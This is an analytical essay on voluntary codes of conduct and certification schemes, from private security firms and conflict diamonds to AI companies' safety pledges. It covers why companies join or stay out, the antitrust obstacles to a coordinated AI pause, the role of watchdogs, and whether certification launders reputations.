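Suppose two security companies are deciding whether to join a code of conduct. One already trains and vets its guards, while the other is careless. Each weighs the extra profit from customers who prefer members against the yearly cost of complying plus the expected cost of a breach. That expected cost is the yearly chance of getting caught multiplied by the $500,000 either company would lose.

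At first nobody audits the members, and both the careful company and the careless one join. Membership brings in $60,000 of extra profit a year, and fees and paperwork cost $10,000. The chance of getting caught is 1 per cent for the careful company and 8 per cent for the careless one.

Then the association introduces audits. The careful company's costs rise to $55,000 and its chance of getting caught rises to 2 per cent, because auditors find honest mistakes too. The careless company can pay the same $55,000 and try to fool the auditor, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught, or it can spend $170,000 a year on audits, training and vetting, which cuts that chance to 2 per cent. Customers now trust members more and give them more work, so the extra profit rises to $160,000.

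| Company | Extra profit | Cost of complying | Expected cost of a breach | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, no audits | $60,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | +$45,000 |
| Careless, no audits | $60,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | +$10,000 |
| Careful, audits | $160,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 | +$95,000 |
| Careless, audits, tries to fool the auditor | $160,000 | $55,000 | $200,000 | −$95,000 |
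| Careless, audits, reforms | $160,000 | $170,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |

Membership is now worth more than twice as much to the careful company, and the careless one leaves. If a large customer made membership worth more than $180,000 a year, the careless company would do better to reform and stay.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski separate a company's decision to join from its later decision to follow the rules, which is likely to depend on monitoring. In the example, audits make reform cheaper than cheating, but only customers can make joining worthwhile.

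The result therefore depends on customers noticing the audits. If the extra profit had stayed at $60,000, even the careful company would have lost $5,000 a year and left. It needs more than $110,000 in extra profit to be better off than before the audits, so a well-run company may have good reason to oppose them.

Strict rules can also leave a club too small to matter. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, model a conflict between two effects. Each new member makes the club's name less valuable to the others, while companies that stay out enjoy the public benefit without contributing to it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, studied programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which can reward members with lighter regulation as well as a better reputation. The programmes with the largest regulatory rewards tended to have the fewest members. They trace this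 to how agencies design the programmes. An agency that offers to relax its rules probably demands more from applicants first.

### The security code's missing signatories

The private security code comes close to a real test of the example. It had 708 signatories by September 2013, according to *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013). ICoCA, the association set up to check them, began work that month. Its launch announcement gives a figure of 135 participants, which may include governments and human rights groups. So at most 135 companies, or 19 per cent of the signatories, took part.

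Mergers and closures can't explain the gap, because both figures are from the same month. Some companies may have waited to see how the association worked, but in late 2025 it still had 177 companies, a quarter of the number that had signed the Code.

The most likely explanation is that signing required almost nothing, while joining meant fees, outside scrutiny and, in time, an audit. Signing alone also had some value, because at first it met the UN's membership condition for guard contracts. But with 708 names on the list, a customer could learn little about any one company from its signature. This is an inference from the incentives and the timing, not from anything said by the companies that stayed out.

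Many security companies outside ICoCA probably had customers who didn't care about membership. In its pitch to security companies, ICoCA (2020) names clients such as FIFA, GE and Maersk, and says members are becoming "preferred suppliers" for organisations in difficult places. A company that guards local warehouses gains little from being preferred by such clients.

ICoCA (2022) reports that in Iraq, where it has a "critical mass" of members, more and more clients have made membership compulsory. Once enough members compete for a contract, a client can require membership without running short of bidders. Belonging to such a large club no longer makes a company stand out, but membership is still valuable because a company can't bid without it. ICoCA made these claims while trying to raise money and recruit members, though they are consistent with Iraq having more member companies than any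 other country.

ICoCA has also made it easier to join. Without its affiliates, which need no certification, it would have only 107 companies.

### Platforms outside the Christchurch Call

A company has little reason to quit an initiative if membership requires nothing of it. A platform that loses interest in the Christchurch Call, for example, can stop attending meetings and remain listed as a supporter. Formal exits are therefore hard to find, and the list does not reliably show who still takes part.

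Twitter, one of the Call's first supporters, did leave a more demanding scheme, the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation, in May 2023 under Elon Musk. The code required detailed reports, and the European Commission had criticised Twitter's first one that February for lacking data. The cost of reporting and Musk's dislike of content moderation probably both contributed. Twitter still had to comply with the EU's binding rules for large platforms, which applied from that August.

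Sites like 4chan, whose users value its light moderation, probably stayed out because a reputation for removing extremist content could drive those users away.

### AI companies that signed Seoul and published nothing

Six of the 20 Seoul signatories had no safety framework or comparable document by December 2025. Of the six, Mistral has come closest to a public defence by complaining that a safety index penalised open models, but that complaint was about the index's grading rather than the missing framework.

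A change of business plausibly explains why two of the others, Inflection AI and 01.AI, had no framework for frontier models. Inflection AI lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed. The founder of 01.AI said in early 2025 that the company would stop training the very largest models. A framework would have brought either company few customers, and nobody could penalise them for not having one. A change of business doesn't explain Zhipu or MiniMax, which kept developing powerful models.

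Most Chinese developers never signed the Seoul commitments. The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, joined a domestic pledge instead. They made similar promises to test models for severe threats and disclose the models' limits, but the pledge does not share Seoul's focus on red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show its support for AI.

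Companies that joined the domestic pledge could also hope to please their regulator and perhaps influence the next rules, which the Seoul commitments could not offer. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced the pledge, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Earlier proposals from the same alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. Singer does not say that companies signed for these reasons.

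### Google and Meta in Paris

Neither Google nor Meta seems to have given a public reason for not signing the Paris Declaration. A general reluctance to make safety promises is unlikely to be the reason, since both companies signed the Seoul commitments and, six weeks before Paris, the White House accord.

A better guess is that they objected to the Paris clause on national safety standards, which has no counterpart in the White House accord. The guess fits Meta, which also refused to sign the EU's code for AI developers in 2025. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to explain. The guess fits Google less well, because Google signed that code.

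Google and Meta may also have stayed out of loyalty to the US government, which did not sign either, although Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American too and signed. Google and Meta may also be late, since the declaration is still open to new signatories.

### The fear that rivals will carry on

A certified member of ICoCA can win customers from security companies outside the association, but an AI developer that keeps a promise to halt a dangerous model will probably lose customers to developers that don't halt.

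Suppose two developers would each accept a $1 billion loss to avoid a shared danger. If both pause, each loses $1 billion and the danger recedes. If only one pauses, it loses $5 billion and the danger remains, because its rival builds the model anyway. Both would prefer a joint pause, but neither will go first without good reason to believe that the other will follow.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that each developer may think itself more careful than its rivals and so conclude that its own pause would make the world less safe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

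In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Their signatures do not commit any company to anything, but they suggest that a lack of conviction is not what keeps companies from making commitments.

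### Competition law

Even if developers trusted one another, an agreement to pause might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look very much like one of these.

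Felstead tests the point on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, the others pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, because there is no agreement.
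- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a joint one, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court might condemn it automatically.

The law therefore discourages the features that would make a pause credible. Duties to notify rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for defection would reassure the participants, but they would also prove that an agreement existed. Safety may not be a defence either. The Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

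On 18 September, less than three months after Felstead's article, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the suit focuses on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

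The plaintiffs will have to prove there was an agreement. Public support for the same idea from four executives is much weaker evidence than a contract with dates and penalties. But the suit may still deter companies, because their lawyers now know that public support can lead to a claim.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

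Hawley's concern is reasonable, since companies could present an agreement to delay expensive products as a safety measure. Amodei's waiver would protect conversations but not an agreement to stop, which carries the greatest legal risk. Felstead wants officials to publish guidance on when courts should weigh the merits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. He thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. However, he sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon.

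Competition law is a poor excuse for ignoring the existing AI commitments. Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, and it can publish a safety framework without agreeing with a competitor on output. The lawsuit also doesn't readily explain why Google did not sign the Paris Declaration. Two of Google's co-defendants, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it, and Google itself signed the White House accord alongside several rivals 11 days after the plaintiffs filed.

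## Campaign groups and outside researchers as enforcers

Watchdogs such as METR and The Midas Project have no legal power over the AI companies they check. They can find out what a company did, compare that with what it promised, and publish the difference. The company loses nothing until customers cancel orders, investors question the board, a court hears a claim or legislators write a rule.

The effect of an accusation therefore depends on who can act on it. The Midas Project graded the Seoul signatories in February 2025, but no authority could penalise the companies that got an F. A year later, the group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework, and this time California's Attorney General had the power to sue under SB 53.

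### Seats inside the security and diamond schemes

Some watchdogs have a formal role in the schemes they monitor. Civil society directors can block decisions on ICoCA's board, but companies and governments can too. This makes the civil society veto more useful for stopping a bad decision than for getting a company punished. The veto also has not led ICoCA to name the companies behind its complaints figures.

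Civil society groups have no vote in the Kimberley Process. Shamiso Mtisi, a Zimbabwean campaigner who then coordinated the Civil Society Coalition, said in IPIS's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019) that the scheme had three partners on paper but governments dominated it.

The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in Dubai in 2025 that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that others submitted no annual reports. It also called many of the visits "tick-box" exercises. As an observer, the coalition cannot order a visit.

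A seat also gives a watchdog access but limits what it can publish. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* argues that the scheme's strict confidentiality rules weaken accountability. An outside group can publish whatever it finds, but governments and companies don't have to give it access.

Observers who speak bluntly may also face hostility. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zimbabwe civil society allege that a number of states continue to derail* describes Chinese officials repeatedly interrupting a speech in which Mtisi said that certified diamonds still fuelled violence, then leaving the session when they failed to stop him.

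### Why Global Witness and IMPACT left

The two groups whose investigations led to the Kimberley Process both gave up on it. Ian Smillie, who had led Partnership Africa Canada's work on diamonds, left before either group did. He ended his participation in June 2009, according to Global Witness (2009).

Global Witness resigned as an observer of the Kimberley Process on 5 December 2011, a month after the participants approved diamond exports from Marange, where Zimbabwean soldiers had killed miners. Its founding director, Charmian Gooch, wrote that the approval had turned a conflict prevention scheme into "a cynical corporate accreditation scheme" (Global Witness, 2011). She also cited the scheme's failure to stop the trade in Ivorian conflict diamonds or to act on years of rule-breaking by Venezuela.

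She complained more broadly that governments would not hold each other to account, and that the industry had escaped regulation by promising its own controls. Nine years later, nobody independent was verifying the industry's warranties. Global Witness wanted governments to require diamond companies by law to undergo outside audits and publish regular reports.

Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, conceded that the Kimberley Process was imperfect but replied that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged", according to Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011).

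Partnership Africa Canada stayed for another six years and changed its name to IMPACT. In 2016 civil society groups boycotted the United Arab Emirates' year as chair over what they considered lax trading practices. IMPACT's *Non-profit announces departure from conflict diamonds certification scheme* (2017) also reports that in 2016 its researchers found diamonds from the Central African Republic entering the legal trade through Cameroon, despite the embargo. The group hoped the 2017 reform talks would tighten controls and widen the definition of a conflict diamond.

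They did neither, and on 14 December 2017, the last day of the plenary in Brisbane, IMPACT's director, Joanne Lebert, announced that the group was leaving the Kimberley Process. She gave two main reasons (IMPACT 2017). The first was that governments' controls could not show where a diamond came from, so certificates gave buyers "a false confidence". The second was that participants had grown more tolerant of personal attacks on campaigners. Such attacks affected the value of IMPACT's seat, because an observer can do little except speak.

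### Why the coalition stayed

According to Sanderson's *‘Blood diamond’ agreement fails consumers, says NGO* (2018), IMPACT's departure left only one international campaign group in the scheme. Two months later, nine African and European members of the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition met in Antwerp and chose Mtisi's organisation, the Zimbabwe Environmental Law Association, to coordinate their work.

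JCK's *Why So Many Hate The Kimberley Process—But Don’t Leave* explains why campaign groups stayed in the Kimberley Process. Some members come from countries where criticising the government is dangerous, and the meetings give them a relatively safe place to do it. They can also confront officials who ignore newspapers and campaigns. Mtisi said those officials would not listen to people who "scream outside the formal systems". Some groups also receive government funding partly because they take part.

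The safety is only relative, since Farai Maguwu, now the coalition's vice-coordinator, was detained in 2010 after briefing the scheme's monitor about Marange. Still, a small group in Zimbabwe or Cameroon had more to lose by leaving than a group based in London or Ottawa, which could keep its access to parliaments and the international press.

In March 2020, according to IPIS, the coalition decided to stay in the Kimberley Process but to do more through other international bodies and at the national and regional levels. It chose to focus on sharing the benefits of mining, reducing violence and protecting land rights. Its members said they mostly got "a blank stare" when they mentioned the Kimberley Process in mining communities.

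### What leaving achieved

Leaving did not force the Kimberley Process to reform. It still uses its original definition of a conflict diamond, 15 years after Global Witness left and nine years after IMPACT did. Zimbabwe even chaired it in 2023. The departures could not interrupt trade either, because governments issue the certificates that exporters need.

Later events have also weakened Izhakoff's argument for staying. The coalition stayed engaged, but its lobbying for a wider definition failed again in Dubai. *KP Must Meet Minimum Expectations, says Civil Society* (Jeffay, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the coalition was complaining that participants had failed to agree on a plenary communiqué for three years running. That December's plenary also ended without one, according to IDEX Online.

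The departures ended the founders' implied endorsement of the scheme and put their criticisms in the press, though it is hard to find any sign that diamond buyers changed their habits. IMPACT kept working with the coalition, and both later signed a critique of the scheme with IPIS and others. Having some critics inside the scheme and others outside probably works better than having them all in one place. Leaving was reasonable for groups that could continue their work elsewhere, but it gave them no new way to make governments act.

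### Scoring the promises to the White House

Outside researchers can check more when companies make their promises in public. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues checked all 16 companies in a 2025 study.

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the wording of the text. One question was whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They applied every question to each of the 16 companies, 480 checks in all, by searching the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if these contained enough evidence that the answer was yes.

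Two researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments, which suggests that companies could also have read them differently.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 per cent. Anthropic got 80 per cent and Google 76.7 per cent, while Apple came last with four points, or 13.3 per cent. The average was about 53 per cent, although it varies by about one percentage point between versions of the paper.

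| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Mark or trace AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
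| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The paper gives two average scores for the commitment to protect them, because its text gives Palantir zero and its table gives the company full marks. The commitment ranks last on either average, and at least ten companies score zero.

The best result is less impressive than it looks because half the companies had no models that produced sound or images and therefore got those points automatically.

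On some questions, almost no company scored. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, or that their tests covered every danger on the White House's list.

The first seven companies scored 69 per cent on average, and the eight that joined in September scored about 45 per cent. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments better. If so, a high score is weak evidence that signing changed what a company did.

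The researchers mainly criticize how the commitments were designed. Companies made their promises publicly, but nobody set up a way to monitor what they did or report it to the public. The researchers recommend that future texts name a specific goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. They also want promises that suit each company's business, since protecting model weights means little to a firm that hardly develops models. Finally, they call for a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

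### What public documents miss

In this study, a zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to earn each security point, so others could probably disclose more.

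The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so they had few ways to catch a false statement in a company's own documents.

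They did not accept every claim, however. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but got no point because it did not say the programme covered its AI systems.

A company can therefore raise its score by improving its website. This still has some value, because it gives outsiders a specific claim to test and, if the claim is false, possible grounds for a lawsuit. The researchers praise Anthropic for a page that lists each of its promises alongside what it has done.

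Scoring may also give companies a reason to disclose less. Under a rubric like this one, a company earns zero whether it admits that a safeguard is missing or says nothing, but the admission could end up in a headline or a legal complaint. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because outsiders rarely learn what a company decided not to publish.

### Access, expertise and money

Better evidence would require skilled testers with access to the models. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies in the study with agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Independent researchers who probe a product without permission may face legal action. Half the companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, which should have encouraged independent testing.

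Watchdogs also need funding for their investigations, and companies can use its source against them. In 2025 the mining company Letšeng Diamonds complained to the Kimberley chair about a video that the coalition had shown participants. Bin Sulayem told the plenary that the company questioned the video's accuracy, some of its sources and how carefully the coalition had checked its claims. He also mentioned that the EU had paid for it.

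The EU, which funded the video, is a participant with its own position in the scheme's disputes, though that doesn't make the video wrong. A company that thinks a watchdog has misrepresented it also deserves a chance to reply. Watchdogs could reduce complaints of this kind by sending the company their findings before publication and including its reply.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its litigation with Elon Musk to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that the groups considered the subpoenas too broad and a form of intimidation.

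Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had worked on SB 53, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for Encode and one for him personally, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). In Calvin's account, included in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which was then before the legislature. The Midas Project received a similar demand that covered its communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

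OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards. Calvin says Musk has nothing to do with Encode.

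Kwon's question about funding is fair, because Musk runs a rival AI developer and the public should know if a competitor is paying for a campaign. But OpenAI could have asked about money and contacts with Musk without demanding everything Calvin had written about a state bill.

Both groups still criticised OpenAI publicly in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute a few months after the subpoenas. A smaller group without its own lawyer might have avoided the risk by not writing a report, and the public would not have known.

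### When publicity changes conduct

Campaigners' greatest success with diamonds came before the Kimberley Process existed. In 1997 a dealer in Antwerp, talking about diamonds from war zones such as Angola, told Charmian Gooch of Global Witness, "If I don't buy them somebody else will". The group exposed the trade in 1998, and just over four years later dozens of governments were checking diamond certificates at their borders.

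The UN ban on UNITA's diamonds also played a part, but publicity brought the threat of a boycott, which gave even honest sellers a reason to want enforcement. A common certificate also addressed the Antwerp dealer's excuse by requiring competitors to refuse the same stones.

Publicity achieved much less at Marange. The outcry over the killings probably helped delay exports, but the participants eventually let them resume. The industry was the same and the evidence was at least as strong, but the accused was now a government with a vote rather than a rebel army, and other governments had reason to avoid a precedent that could later be used against them.

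In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the people who could change the rules expected to lose more by doing nothing than by acting. That is discouraging for the protection of AI model weights, the lowest-scoring item in the White House study. Customers can't see how well a company guards its weights, and a theft might not affect the service they pay for, so a bad score alone gives them little reason to leave.

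## Whether certification launders reputations

Customers who can't see how a company behaves may go by its certificate, or by its name on a list of signatories. Critics of voluntary schemes object that this lets badly run companies launder their reputations. Their argument has four premises:

1. Joining a scheme makes people trust a company more.
2. Members behave no better than other companies, or only slightly better.
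3. Outsiders can't tell the good members from the bad ones.
4. As trust rises, people stop pressing for stricter rules.

If all four premises are true, a careless company gains trust it has not earned and avoids the law that would have made it change. But some could be true and others false, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

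Suppose 100 of 1,000 security firms are bad, so a buyer who picks a firm at random has a 10 per cent chance of hiring a bad one. Every firm applies for a certificate. A lax test and a strict test both pass 95 per cent of the good firms, but the lax test passes 90 per cent of the bad firms and the strict test only 20 per cent.

| | Lax test | Strict test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good firms certified | 855 | 855 |
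| Bad firms certified | 90 | 20 |
| Chance that a certified firm is bad | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| Chance that an uncertified firm is bad | 18% | 64% |

The lax certificate lowers the buyer's risk by only half a percentage point. A certificate multiplies the odds that a firm is good by the pass rate for good firms divided by the pass rate for bad ones. The odds start at 9 to 1. The lax test multiplies them by 1.06, to 9.5 to 1, and the strict test by 4.75, to about 43 to 1. A buyer who mistakes the lax certificate for the strict one underestimates the risk by a factor of four.

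The result is worse if bad firms are more likely to apply. If all 100 bad firms apply but only 400 of the 900 good ones do, the lax test certifies 380 good firms and 90 bad ones. A certified firm then has a 19 per cent chance of being bad, almost twice the 10 per cent rate across the market. With the strict test, the chance is 5 per cent.

Something similar happened with TRUSTe, which gave websites a seal of trustworthiness. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against the ratings of SiteAdvisor, a security service whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. Edelman explains in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications* (2009) that certifiers like TRUSTe did little to verify the sites they certified, which attracted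 untrustworthy applicants.

### Do members behave better?

The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical industry. Its main trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Members had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. But they set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no member for falling short during the programme's first decade.

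King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using federal pollution records for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Companies that joined the program were dirtier than their peers and afterwards improved more slowly than non-members.

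The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They are more confident that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts that Responsible Care had not caused. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, still publishes such figures. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017.

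Later studies are divided. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and also found the programme ineffective. Their safety study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, covers accidents that kill someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) lists it among the studies that found an improvement. Both results may be right. Accidents cost the industry billions of dollars a year, so a company has its own reasons to use what other members teach it about preventing them. It gains much less from cutting pollution that it doesn't have to pay for.

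From 2005 the association required outside audits, which should have made the test stricter. An early draft of a study by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna reported that members then began to pollute less than non-members. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant average effect on accidents either.

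The UN Global Compact requires even less than Responsible Care did. To join, a company sends a letter from its chief executive supporting ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It then reports on itself every year. Nobody verifies the reports, and the UN expels companies only for failing to send them. Critics call the result "bluewashing", after the colour of the UN flag.

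Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested this charge against the UN Global Compact, using an analyst firm's yearly ratings of 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010. The ratings covered "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste or a labour scandal among suppliers. Relative to non-members over the same years, members' strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations after joining, but their concerns also rose, by about 0.7. Members apparently took inexpensive steps without fixing the problems that were costly to address.

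Only 42 of the companies were members, which is a small sample for judging a worldwide programme. Analysts might also examine a company more closely if it advertises its principles, although Berliner and Prakash found no sign that members' problems received extra scrutiny. The result held when they compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profits.

These findings apply best to schemes that resemble the ones studied. The Paris Call on cyberspace resembles the Global Compact, since supporters sign general principles and nobody checks compliance. The Seoul commitments are closer to early Responsible Care, because each company sets its own thresholds. Private security certification is most like Responsible Care after 2005, because outside auditors examine management systems, and the later studies suggest that such audits may not change conduct.

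Audits can still work. Berliner and Prakash cite research finding that ISO 14001, an audited standard, improved American factories' compliance with clean air law, though a British study found no such benefit. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which a government regulator backed. The US State Department could fill the regulator's role for ICoCA's members. The Kimberley Process is the hardest to compare, because customs officers can refuse a parcel whatever the dealer's reputation.

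### What outsiders can see

King and Lenox argue that a common programme can act as a "smoke screen" because the companies that belong to it look alike. Without it, they would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders identify the bad ones.

Researchers could see past the chemical industry's misleading image only because American law makes each plant report its emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Private security is one of them, since no public register lists every shooting by a guard. AI companies publish their safety frameworks, but customers can't check whether the companies' internal safeguards work.

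### Whether pledges weaken support for regulation

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less eager for strict regulation, and the effect was largest when every company in an industry joined. A 2017 version reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. On that evidence, the Seoul commitments should do little to reduce demand for law, because most Chinese developers never signed them.

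Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*) found even less of an effect in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In one, participants who read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste thought the company more moral and credible, which supports the premise that pledges raise trust. But their support for a law on bottle deposits did not change significantly, and Coca-Cola became no better at persuading them to support or oppose it.

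The other experiment concerned insecticides that harm bees. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about three points out of 100. They were more likely to think that companies were already fixing the problem, which lowered their support, but also more likely to think that Walmart would not fight a law, which raised it. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with voluntary efforts by a whole industry, they found no effect in the full sample.

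So voters do not seem easily reassured. These experiments do not show whether pledges help a company when it lobbies legislators directly, and AI companies and their trade groups have tried to use pledges this way.

### AI pledges in the fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols under state supervision. In a floor alert opposing it, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, noted that many of its members had signed the voluntary commitments to the White House. CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, made the same point when asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did that September. CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) extended the claim to "other voluntary commitments around the world".

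OpenAI (2024) also cited the White House commitments in its letter against the bill, along with the Seoul Declaration, which governments, not companies, had signed. OpenAI wrote that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies don't sign executive orders, and the voluntary White House commitments came three months before the order.

These letters are good evidence that the industry used its pledges to argue against a law, but weak evidence that this worked, because the pledges were a minor part of its case against the law. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models, and the trade groups also warned of conflicting rules and harm to innovation.

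OpenAI's later request that California treat signatories of the EU code as compliant better fits the charge of reputation laundering. Under the wording of *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), by the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, a signature would have counted as compliance, whatever the developer did next.

OpenAI has since changed its position. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI which speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for mandatory national rules, endorsed four California bills, and said OpenAI had not previously supported some of the bills it now backs. Endorsing a bill commits a company to little until the bill becomes law, but these endorsements are hard to reconcile with the idea that pledges permanently protect companies from regulation.

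### "Conflict-free" diamonds and certified guards

The charge of laundering reputations is strongest for diamonds. Antwerp's trade body promotes stones with a Kimberley certificate as conflict-free. Under the scheme's narrow definition, that was true even of stones from Marange, despite the killings there. Buyers would probably take "conflict-free" to mean that nobody was killed over the stone.

The arithmetic used for the guarding firms also shows the flaw in the diamond label. If customs officers caught every diamond that financed a rebel army, the certificate would be excellent evidence that a stone had not financed rebels. But the officers would pass stones from a mine where police shoot diggers as readily as stones from a peaceful one. Because the two pass rates are the same, the certificate should not change the buyer's mind about whether there was police violence at the mine.

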